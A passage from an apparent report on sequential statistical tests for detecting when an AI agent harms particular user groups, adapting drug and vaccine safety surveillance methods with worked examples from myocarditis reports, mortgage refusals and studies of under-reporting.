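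Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for counts. Let μ be the number of harms expected by now without extra risk, and let *c* be the number observed. When *c* is larger than μ, the log-likelihood ratio is:

LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c* ÷ μ)

The analyst raises a signal as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value, or stops without one when μ reaches a limit *T* set in advance. The critical value keeps the chance of a false alarm over the entire period at 5%. When *T* is 20 expected cases, the critical value is 3.63. If the analyst expected 5 cases by now, 12 cases give an LLR of 3.51, which is just too low, and 13 give 4.42. A single one-sided test at that point would need only 10 cases, so testing repeatedly requires three more.

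The basic version can raise a signal after a single case if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three cases works better. The critical value falls to 3.29, so 12 cases would now be enough for a signal. For a true relative risk of 2, power rises from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average signal comes after 6.62 expected cases instead of 6.96.

In the dilution example, the group of 10,000 users would normally produce 2.5 complaints a month if one harmed user in twenty complains. If the group's risk tripled and the share of harmed users who complain stayed the same, this version of the test would raise a signal after about one month on average. If the risk rose by only half, the chance of a signal would be 49%, and the surveillance would run for up to eight months. Raising *T* to 50 would increase the chance to 83% but could take 20 months, and the agent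 would probably have changed substantially by then. These figures are for one group and one harm, with no correction for the other 4,999 tests.

The method has a decent record in medicine. Davis reports that US monitoring found about twice the risk of seizures in children who received a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine as in those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. Further analyses confirmed this, and the official recommendations changed. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on insurance data in which MaxSPRT found the known harms of four of five drugs and raised no signal for two control drugs.

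In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues at Pfizer (2025) reviewed 18 studies that monitored vaccines in near real time, and found no such studies of other medicines. They suggest that vaccines suit the approach because exposure is brief and reactions tend to appear within a known period. An agent's task is arguably more like a vaccine dose than like years of daily pills, at least when the harm becomes visible within days.

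Sequential tests also assume that old data stay the same. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, show that a small correction can badly weaken control of false alarms. In their example, a third of the cases should fall in the risk period after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. The first four cases all fall there, which has a probability of 1.2%. This is below the planned limit of 2.5% for that look, so the analyst raises a signal. Later, one of the four turns out to belong outside the period. The probability of three or more out of four is 11%, far above the limit. Silva and Maro recommend deciding in advance how many records might change and setting stricter thresholds to allow for it. Complaints about agents would need the same allowance, since companies merge duplicates, reverse refunds and correct users' details.

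Bias can cause more false alarms than repeated looks do. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They used 93 negative controls, which are outcomes, such as a bruised toe, that the 2009 swine flu vaccine should not cause. They checked US health records once a month for nine months and counted how many of these outcomes raised a signal.

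| Adjustment | False signals, compared with the previous year's rates | False signals, compared with the same people at other times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Calibration means estimating the typical size of the bias from the negative controls and then requiring a result to stand out from that bias. When the comparison was the previous year's rates, calibration removed more false signals than MaxSPRT did. When Schuemie and colleagues compared people with themselves, they found hardly any bias to remove. The real data contained no known harms, so this experiment could not measure how many true signals the adjustments would miss. In simulations, both adjustments often increased the number missed. For a travel-booking agent, complaints about bad weather might serve as a negative control.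 If one group appears to have an excess of those complaints too, the comparison is probably biased.

### A test in the form of a bet

MaxSPRT requires an expected count and a planned end. An anytime-valid test does not need a planned end, because an analyst can check it after every new observation without raising its overall false-alarm rate. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, built one for streams of reports. Their test requires knowing each group's share of the system's users, and it checks whether the group's share of the reports is too high by comparison.

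Take a group that makes up 10% of users. The analyst tolerates up to twice that share among the reports, because some groups may complain more readily than others. The null hypothesis is then that each report has a probability of at most 0.2 of coming from the group. The analyst starts with one unit of evidence and bets against this hypothesis. With a stake of λ, each new report multiplies the evidence by:

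1 + λ × (*x* − 0.2)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. With a stake of 0.4, a report from the group multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 0.2, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is lower, the analyst loses on average.

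A gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays only fair games, never goes into debt and leaves on reaching 290 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of getting there. The gambler's average holding cannot exceed 1, and if the chance were higher, those wins alone would push the average above 1. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so the analyst can check the data after every report.

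Dai and colleagues tested 29 groups and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm, so each group's threshold was 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290. Suppose half of all reports come from the group in the example. Each report then adds an average of ½ ln 1.32 + ½ ln 0.92 = 0.097 to the logarithm of the evidence. The logarithm of 290 is 5.67, so reaching the threshold takes about 5.67 ÷ 0.097, or 58, reports. After 29 reports from the group and 29 from other people, the evidence is about 280, and one more report from the group takes it past the threshold.

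The stake affects only the speed of the test. A stake of 1 would reach the threshold in about 31 reports. But if the group's true share were 0.25, a stake of 1 would lose evidence on average and might never raise an alarm, while a stake of 0.4 would take about 825 reports. The analyst can change the stake at any time and keep the bet fair, as long as the new stake depends only on earlier reports. Dai and colleagues used a rule that adjusts the stake automatically. On past vaccine and mortgage data, their test identified groups already known to be harmed.

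Because the evidence multiplies with each report, correcting for many groups takes fewer extra reports than one might expect. In the hand calculation, testing one group would take about 24 reports, testing 29 groups about 58, and running 5,000 tests about 111. All three numbers would be much larger with a weaker excess, since the group in this example sends five times its share of the reports. Dai and colleagues found that the correction caused only a minor delay on the vaccine reports.

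An analyst who wants to control the false discovery rate can use e-BH, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for this kind of evidence. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that e-BH works however the tests depend on one another. With 5,000 tests and a 10% rate, a single discovery needs evidence of 50,000, but ten discoveries need only 5,000 each. For the procedure to be valid whenever the analyst stops, *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) requires each group's bet to remain fair to someone who sees the reports from all the groups. A bet may fail this requirement if complaints from one group predict those from another and the bet ignores the connection. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) identifies a causal condition under which evidence built separately for each group can meet the requirement.

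The usual threshold is also stricter than it has to be. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that a nominal 5% test might, for instance, have a true error rate of only 3.2%. An analyst who can calculate this gap can use a lower threshold, especially when monitoring has a fixed end date.

A bigger drawback for agents is that the evidence shrinks during a long quiet period. If the group's share is 0.2 for 500 reports, a constant stake of 0.4 typically reduces the evidence to about 1/270. If an update then raises the share to a half, it takes about 58 reports for the evidence to return to 1, and another 58 to reach the threshold. An adjustable stake loses less evidence during the quiet period. The analyst could also restart the test with each release, but would have to divide the allowed error among the releases to keep the overall guarantee.

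The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, an older method from quality control, handles this by never letting the running total fall below zero. The tradeoff is that it controls the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences in a clinical model's error rates between patient groups, and describes this as "an initial probe", not a validated monitoring tool.

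### Searching for groups nobody listed

All these tests need a list of groups, but the harmed group may be a combination nobody thought to list, such as older Portuguese speakers who use a screen reader and pay by bank transfer.

The tree-based scan statistic searches a hierarchy of categories. In drug safety, this is usually a tree of diagnoses, with specific conditions as the leaves and broad disease categories as the branches. *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* (Russo, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For every leaf and branch, the analyst compares the observed count with the expected one, often using the same LLR as MaxSPRT, and notes the highest score in the tree. A computer then generates many artificial datasets in which nothing is wrong and records the highest score in each. The p-value of a leaf or branch is the share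 of those highest scores that exceed its own. Since the artificial datasets go through the same search, the p-values already account for the number of categories searched and the overlaps between branches.

For agents, an analyst could build the tree from groups of users, and the scan would then suggest how broad the harmed group is. Suppose each of three age bands of Portuguese speakers is expected to produce 4 complaints. If the counts are 8, 9 and 10, the highest score for any one band is 3.2, while Portuguese speakers as a whole score 6.9, which suggests a language problem. If the counts are 4, 4 and 12, the third band scores 5.2 and Portuguese speakers as a whole score only 2.2.

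Russo and colleagues prove that the chance of flagging any harmless branch stays below the threshold, as long as every branch without extra risk contains only leaves without extra risk. That condition fails if opposite effects cancel, for example if an update harms users in Portugal exactly as much as it helps users in Brazil. They consider this unlikely in many medical settings. Confounding is a more practical concern. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, describes the method as susceptible to confounding, like other signal-screening methods.

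Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill's Bias Scan, a subset scanning method that doesn't need a tree, looks for the combination of attribute values where a model's predicted probabilities differ most from actual outcomes. If there are four attributes with ten values each, and a group can include any selection of values for each attribute, there are about 1.1 trillion possible groups. Bias Scan avoids checking them all by searching one attribute at a time. If one attribute is language, it holds the other three fixed and sorts the ten languages by how far outcomes exceed predictions. Mathematical properties of the score guarantee that the best selection consists of the languages at the top of that list, so Bias Scan has to check about ten selections instead of 1,023. It then does the same for the next attribute, and continues until the score stops improving.

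The search can stop at a group that scores higher than similar groups but not the highest overall, so the analyst repeats it from random starting points. To judge significance, the analyst runs the whole search on simulated data in which the predictions are correct. A search over a trillion groups finds strong patterns by chance, so a small group needs far more harm than predicted to stand out. The method requires a predicted probability of harm for each task and a record of what happened, including for tasks where nothing went wrong, so complaints alone would not be enough.

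Both scans can use only recorded attributes. Clustering methods instead group cases that have similar data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried this on two medical image classifiers, one that looked for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and another for cancer in skin lesions. A separate, general-purpose image model turned each picture into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then used these numbers and the classifier's predictions to sort the pictures into 15 groups. For the X-rays, it consistently found groups in which the classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with around 90% in most groups. For the skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images in which the classifier was right 5% of the time.

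*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a follow-up by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues published in October 2026, examined the X-ray task in more detail, with 22,281 test images. Overall accuracy was 87%.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from recorded attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
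| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from everyone else's | 11 | 8 |

The follow-up used a Bonferroni correction for these comparisons. In both studies, the researchers formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so the search is unlikely to have produced the gaps by chance.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier had called almost every image positive. Nearly all the errors in a group chosen that way will be false positives, whoever the patients are. The skin-lesion group probably has a similar explanation, since only 17 of its 738 lesions were malignant and the classifier must have called nearly all the others cancer. A doctor can use these groups to judge when to distrust the output, but they don't identify a kind of patient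 whom the system harms.

Another group in the follow-up is more informative. The classifier was 76% accurate on this group, whose images often showed pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on the group, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is modest and was measured on only 200 annotated images, but it suggests that the group reflected a real weakness in the classifier.

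Several other groups had no clear explanation, even though the dataset had unusually rich records. The groups also depended on the image model. A model trained on medical images produced four groups linked to lung disease, whereas the general-purpose model had produced none. An operator could cluster agents' task transcripts in the same way and might find that failures are concentrated in, for example, requests that mix two languages. But these studies used past images with known answers, whereas for many agent tasks nobody has checked whether the result was right.

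### Exaggerated effects and fresh data

A group that passes a strict threshold usually has a real problem, but its estimated risk tends to be too high because chance has also raised the estimate. Suppose the ten real effects in the opening example are all relative risks of 2. Among those that pass the 5% threshold, the typical estimate is about 2.2. Among the few that pass the Bonferroni threshold, it is about 3.7, because only badly inflated estimates can pass. An operator who ranks problems by estimated size will therefore tend to overestimate those at the top of the list, especially if the groups are small.

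Early safety signals in medicine sometimes fade. Gandhi and colleagues cite the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early in its rollout, monitoring signalled a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but the increase did not last as surveillance continued. The early result may have been partly due to chance. It may also have been partly due to differences between people who get a vaccine first and those who get it later, which Gandhi and colleagues mention as a source of bias. The first users of a new AI agent are also unlikely to be typical.

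Shrinkage reduces this exaggeration, and retesting the flagged groups on data that was not used to choose them removes it. Retesting also removes most false alarms. If the operator retests the roughly 258 alarms from the opening example on an equal amount of new data, again at 5%, about 6.4 true and 12.5 false alarms remain. A third round leaves about 5.1 true and 0.6 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real. However, the operator must wait for two more periods while the harm continues, and the three rounds together miss about half of the real effects.

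Follow-up of signals is not routine, even for vaccines. In Gandhi and colleagues' review, only six of the 18 studies went beyond detecting signals to evaluate them with a stronger design. For agents, the new data should ideally come from the version that produced the signal, since an update may have removed the fault or added another. New data of the same kind will repeat any bias in the old data, such as one group being more willing to complain.

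## Tests on past reports where the harmed group is already known

A false-alarm guarantee covers only what the test measures. A valid test can show that Portuguese speakers send more than their share of complaints, but they may just be quicker to complain than other users. One way to check whether such alarms point to real harm is to run the test on old data for which later research identified the harmed group. Dai and colleagues did this with the betting test described above, using reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and data on mortgage refusals. Neither dataset involves an AI agent, and the mortgage complaints are simulated.

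### From over-representation to relative risk

In the worked example above, the analyst allowed a group's share of reports to be up to twice its share of users. Call this factor β. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of reports is at most β times its share of users, and the alternative is that it is more. If β is 1.75, the test can never flag a group that makes up 60% of users, because the group would have to send more than 105% of the reports.

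To infer harm from reports, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. The ratio can exceed 1 because reports from people who were not harmed also count. Let ρ be the ratio for all users and ρ(G) the ratio for the group. If ρ(G) is at most *b* times ρ, and the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β, then the group's relative risk compared with all users is at least β ÷ *b*.

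The proof takes three steps. By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals its reporting rate divided by everyone's:

share of reports ÷ share of users = P(report | group) ÷ P(report)

By the definition of ρ, each reporting rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. Substituting gives:

over-representation = [P(harm | group) × ρ(G)] ÷ [P(harm) × ρ] = relative risk × [ρ(G) ÷ ρ]

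The relative risk is therefore the over-representation divided by ρ(G) ÷ ρ. The over-representation is at least β and ρ(G) ÷ ρ is at most *b*, so the relative risk is at least β ÷ *b*. In Dai and colleagues' example, a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, and no group's ρ(G) is more than 25% above ρ. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

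The first step of the proof also shows that the test compares complaint rates per person. These rates can reveal across-the-board harm, but they also depend on people's willingness to complain. The analyst can allow for over-reporting by choosing a larger *b*, but the test can't correct for under-reporting. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but reports each harm half as often as the average user, its over-representation is exactly 1 and the test misses the harm.

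### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

COVID-19 vaccines raise young men's risk of myocarditis, which is inflammation of the heart muscle. Dai and colleagues took the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They fed these reports, in order of arrival, to the test from the earlier calculation, which has a 10% false-alarm limit and 29 groups defined by age, sex or both.

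| β | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Males aged 12–17 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | After 61 reports (23 March 2021) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | After 80 reports (5 April) | After 302 reports (15 May) |

Dai and colleagues also tried two simpler tests that count a group's reports and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the tolerated number by a margin. The margin allows for chance, the number of groups and repeated checks. The guarantee holds exactly in one test and only approximately in the other, which uses a smaller margin.

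*Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations* reports nearly 318 million US doses, of which about 45 million went to people aged 18 to 29. If men received half of those, they account for about 7% of all doses, and a β of 2 allows 14 of the first 100 reports to come from them. The exact test would need 37 reports from them, and the approximate test would need 30. The exact test adds the same margin for every group, which makes harm to small groups harder to detect. For a group with 1% of the doses, the exact test would need 25 of the first 100 reports, while the approximate test would need only 9.

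With β set to 2 and the reports in their real order, the approximate test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports and the exact counting test flagged them after 69. The exact test did not flag the younger males until 30 May, after 530 reports. Dai and colleagues also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. Within 100 reports, the approximate test had flagged a group in all 100 orders, the betting test in about 80 and the exact test in about 20. The real order therefore somewhat favoured the exact test, perhaps because young men made up more of the early reports than of the later ones.

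The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 two months before vaccine safety advisers saw data showing an excess of reports among young people. The National Academies' *Case Studies* (2025) reconstructs the official timeline from public records. Health officials reported no signal for myocarditis on 1 March 2021. On 17 May, an expert group that advised on vaccine safety concluded that the rate of reports was consistent with the expected baseline, though cases seemed more frequent in adolescents, young adults and males. A week later, the group saw data showing more reports than expected among people aged 16 to 24.

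The official monitoring also gives a real example of an average hiding harm. By 12 June, a weekly analysis of health records from nine care organisations showed no signal for all mRNA vaccine recipients combined, with a rate ratio only slightly above 1. For those aged 12 to 39, the ratio was 3.5 and statistically significant.

However, the officials were answering a harder question: whether vaccinated people had more myocarditis than they would have had without the vaccine. The betting test compares young men with other vaccinated people. The National Academies put men's share of ordinary myocarditis cases at 60% to 80%. If the share is 70% and men are half of those vaccinated, men will be over-represented among cases by a factor of 1.4 even if the vaccine causes no myocarditis. A factor of 2 or more leaves some margin above this, but the test can't separate the vaccine's effect from background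 cases.

Dai and colleagues chose a β of 2 for a different reason, based on a second result about the rate of harm within the group. Let *f* be the reporting rate of the group's unharmed members and *t* that of its harmed members, both divided by the reporting rate of the whole population. If a share *I* of the group has suffered the harm, then:

over-representation = *f* + *I* × (*t* − *f*)

They assumed that *f* is at most 2, so any over-representation above 2 means that *I* is above zero, as long as harmed people report more often than unharmed people. This is a weak conclusion, because *I* would be above zero even without a vaccine, since some young men develop myocarditis every year anyway. A stronger conclusion requires a value for *t*, which cannot be estimated from reports alone. For instance, if *f* is 1 and *t* is 2, an over-representation of 1.5 implies that half the group has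 suffered the harm. If the harm is rare, *t* could be in the thousands, and the same over-representation would imply that only a tiny fraction of the group has suffered it.

### Mortgage refusals

The second test used US mortgage applications from 2019. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints from applicants could have revealed the problem. They defined the harm as refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, which compares a person's debts with their income. They kept only applications for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders from people with positive income, which left 183,000 applicants. They assumed that only refused applicants would report. Combinations of sex, race and age gave 115 groups, each with at least 0.1% of applicants.

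No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report a refusal. The probability ranged from 0.9 for the healthiest of four categories to 0.1 for the least healthy. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the healthiest applicants reported with a probability of 0.1 and the least healthy with 0.9, so most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm.

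This table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, over 100 random orders. The average true relative risk of the first group flagged is in brackets.

| β | Healthier applicants report more | All refused applicants report | Healthier applicants report less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
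| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In the first column, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 makes the test about 26 times as slow, and in one of the 100 orders the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The delay depends on the gap between the group's share of reports and the share that the analyst tolerates. For the exact counting test, Dai and colleagues prove that the number of reports needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this gap. If a group sends twice its expected share of reports, its ratio of 2 exceeds a β of 1.2 by 0.8 and a β of 1.8 by 0.2, so the test with the higher β would need about 16 times as many reports.

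The pattern of reporting also affects which group is flagged first. When many reports come from people who haven't suffered the harm, some groups are over-represented for reasons that have little to do with it, so an alarm comes sooner but tends to identify a less severely harmed group. The difference is small with the betting test. The approximate counting test did worse in one case, with a β of 1.6 and the third pattern, where the first groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05 and so were hardly worse off than the average applicant.

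The bound β ÷ *b* does not rule this out. In the third pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so even a β of 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.67. In the second pattern, the largest ratio was 2.3 times the average, and the same β guarantees 0.78. Only the first pattern, where the largest ratio was 1.4 times the average, gives a useful guarantee, of about 1.29. The betting test did much better than these worst cases, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one set of mortgage data, and an analyst with real complaints would not know *b*.

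The relative risk can also mislead because its denominator is all applicants in a group, not just those with healthy finances. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of financially healthy applicants in every group, but 80% of one group and 40% of another have healthy finances. The rate of harm is 8% in the first group and 4% in the second, although the lenders treat equally healthy applicants the same way. Counting an agent's harms per user instead of per task can cause the same problem.

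### The benefits of hindsight

Dai and colleagues knew that myocarditis was the harm to look for. They suggest that case reports in early 2021 could have alerted an analyst to it, and officials already had it on their list of events to monitor when vaccination began. This makes the choice less artificial than it seems, but the list had other entries. If an analyst had tested 20 harms in the same 29 groups, the evidence needed would have risen from 290 to 5,800. At the pace of the first 61 reports, the alarm for young men would then have come after about 93 reports, which VAERS had received by 20 April. That is still early, but the developer of a new agent has no comparable list and can't filter reports by keyword for a fault that nobody has named.

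The government's vaccination data gave coverage by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so Dai and colleagues estimated each combined group's share by multiplying the share of its age group by the share of its sex. This assumes that the proportion of men is the same at every age. The model also treats the shares as fixed, although they changed quickly as more people became eligible. The alarm for males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May came two days before the FDA authorised vaccination for ages 12 to 15, so it was presumably based mostly on reports about 16- and 17-year-olds.

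These errors probably didn't matter for myocarditis. According to *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations*, people under 29 made up 60% of the reports on myocarditis and a related condition, while people aged 12 to 29 received about 19% of the doses. That excess is so large that getting the share of doses wrong by a tenth would change little. When the excess is smaller, an error in a group's share could decide the result. For example, if an operator believes that screen-reader users are 1% of its users but they are really 2%, they will appear over-represented by a factor of 2 even when they send reports in proportion to their numbers.

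Both tests involved a real disparity. Neither included a harm that affects all groups equally, so they offer little evidence on how often the method would flag a disparity where none exists. Testing the method on negative controls, like those Schuemie and colleagues used, would help estimate this.

The simulated mortgage complaints also leave out most of the difficulties of real complaints. In the simulation, the decision to report depends only on a refused applicant's finances, and each applicant decides independently. Real reports may come in waves after a news story or an organised campaign. If a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and the stake is 0.4, then 21 reports in a row from that group raise the evidence from 1 to more than 290. Dai and colleagues note that the assumption of independent reports can be relaxed, but they didn't test the method on coordinated reports.

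### Running the test on complaints about an agent

To run this test, an agent's operator would need reports about a single system, the relevant attributes of each person who reports, and each group's share of users. The groups do not have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest treating batches of a medicine as groups, and an operator could do the same with software versions or connected tools, since the logs should accurately show each one's share of users.

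The operator would also have to decide what relative risk is unacceptable and how much reporting could vary (*b*), then multiply the two to get β. For a relative risk of 1.2 and a *b* of 1.5, β would be 1.8, which was the slowest setting in the mortgage test. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later if alarms come quickly. The operator can reuse the same reports when raising β without invalidating the guarantee.

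The betting test takes longer to flag a small group. If there are 29 groups, β is 2 and one group sends four times its share of reports, the test needs about 56 reports in total when that group makes up 10% of users, and about 715 when it makes up 1%. These figures use the highest stake that Dai and colleagues allow. An agent that draws 250 complaints a month would collect 56 in about a week and 715 in about three months.

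Choosing *b* is hard without measuring who reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path to a public incident database as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI caused it, record it and pass the record on, and biases at these stages multiply. If a group is 20% less likely than average to get through each of three stages, its report-to-incidence ratio is about half the average, and a relative risk of 2 produces almost no over-representation in the reports. In the extreme case, people never report for themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children, all of which reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

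*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the same research group, develops the idea further and compares three kinds of organisation that could collect the reports. The company that runs the system knows when it released updates and can fix a fault, but it can also ignore the findings or withhold them. A business customer, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use the system and press the supplier. An independent body can apply public or legal pressure but knows little beyond what the reports contain. This is a serious handicap for this test, because the body would have to get each group's share of users from the company or estimate it with a survey.

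As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their closest real application was a hospital system's AI scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments. They grouped clinicians' comments by topic after the fact and found types of error that could affect patient safety, but did not run a sequential test. An earlier Mozilla project came closer to identifying a harmed subgroup. Volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and the results suggested that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. No one seems to have published a case of running the over-representation test on complaints about an AI agent.

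An operator could also check a sample of the agent's work instead of relying on complaints. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests this on a language-model system that analyses clinical notes. After each check, the software updates its prediction of where the system performs worst and selects the next case from there, while an anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. People who never complain are as likely as anyone else to be in the pool of cases. But the experiments looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of cases, and rare failures take many checks to find. If an agent harms 1.5% of a group, a reviewer has to check about 67 of that group's cases, on average, to find one harm.

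## Field studies of who reports harm and who stays silent

The over-representation test needs a limit on how much reporting can vary between groups. If an agent harms 2% of users in each of two equally large groups, but harmed users in one group are three times as likely to report it, that group will file about three times as many reports. There seems to be no published measurement of this variation for AI agents, so the measurements here come from reporting about drugs, city services and consumer fraud.

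| | Quiet group | Vocal group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmed users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 2% | 6% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 4 | 12 |

The more vocal group wrongly appears to be three times as badly harmed. Chance would almost never produce so wide a gap, so the difference would be statistically significant, and more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

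### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In general practice, 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions, but in hospitals 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

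If every group failed to report 94% of harms, detection would be slow but no group would look worse than it was, so variation in reporting is more worrying. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, which means the share reported varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. However, this range reflects differences between studies with different methods and settings, not between groups of patients.

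Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national reporting programme. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, reports were made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

### Publicity, warnings and new products

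In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the reports of side effects that followed. They rose from about 6 a month before any media coverage to about 79 a month during four months of critical television news. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, and reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7.

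The coverage changed the mix of reports as well as the number. Suicidal thoughts rose from about 6% of all reported side effects to about 10%, which would also have affected measures of disproportionality. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice or develop symptoms and blame the drug. But their data can't separate this from patients reporting symptoms they already had.

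Women sent 79.1% of the reports around the time of the television coverage and made up 64.5% of the people taking the drug. These proportions imply that women were about twice as likely as men to report, although MacKrill and colleagues call the proportions similar. Whether women also had more side effects is unknown.

Reports of autism after paracetamol use in pregnancy surged even more sharply. *A Noisy Signal?* (Tezel Yalçın, Yalçın and colleagues, 2026) found fewer than 30 a year in the FDA's database before 2022, 562 in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 1,051 in 2025 up to early October. Consumers sent 98.6% of the reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was 69.2, and all four standard measures were far above their thresholds, so requiring them to agree would not have filtered out the signal. Tezel Yalçın and colleagues attribute the surge to politics, media attention and lawsuits. The surge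 alone could not establish its cause, but the paper also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant association when doctors had confirmed the autism diagnoses.

Such cases may be unusual. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had FDA alerts. For 43 of them, the study could also measure the change in reports around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. In the short term, reports rose by at least half after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones.

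The comparison probably misses some real surges, because the sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when reports were often still increasing. For the specific reactions named in alerts, the median one-year change in reports was −5% after real alerts and +59% after sham ones. It's hard to believe that warnings suppress reports that strongly. The lead researchers also worked for a firm that mined the FDA's reports, so they had some interest in showing that the data were reliable.

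Publicity about one product can also affect reports about competing products. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a "ripple effect" in which reports of muscle breakdown increased for other statins after cerivastatin was withdrawn. A widely publicized failure by one shopping agent could likewise prompt complaints about its competitors.

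Another common claim is that reports peak about two years after a drug's launch and then fall, a pattern called the Weber effect. J. C. P. Weber described it in 1984 for one class of painkillers in the UK, where doctors had guidelines for watching new drugs especially closely for two years. He attributed the fall to fewer reports of mild reactions, and said reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for the pattern in 334,984 US reports on 62 newer drugs. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline had one.

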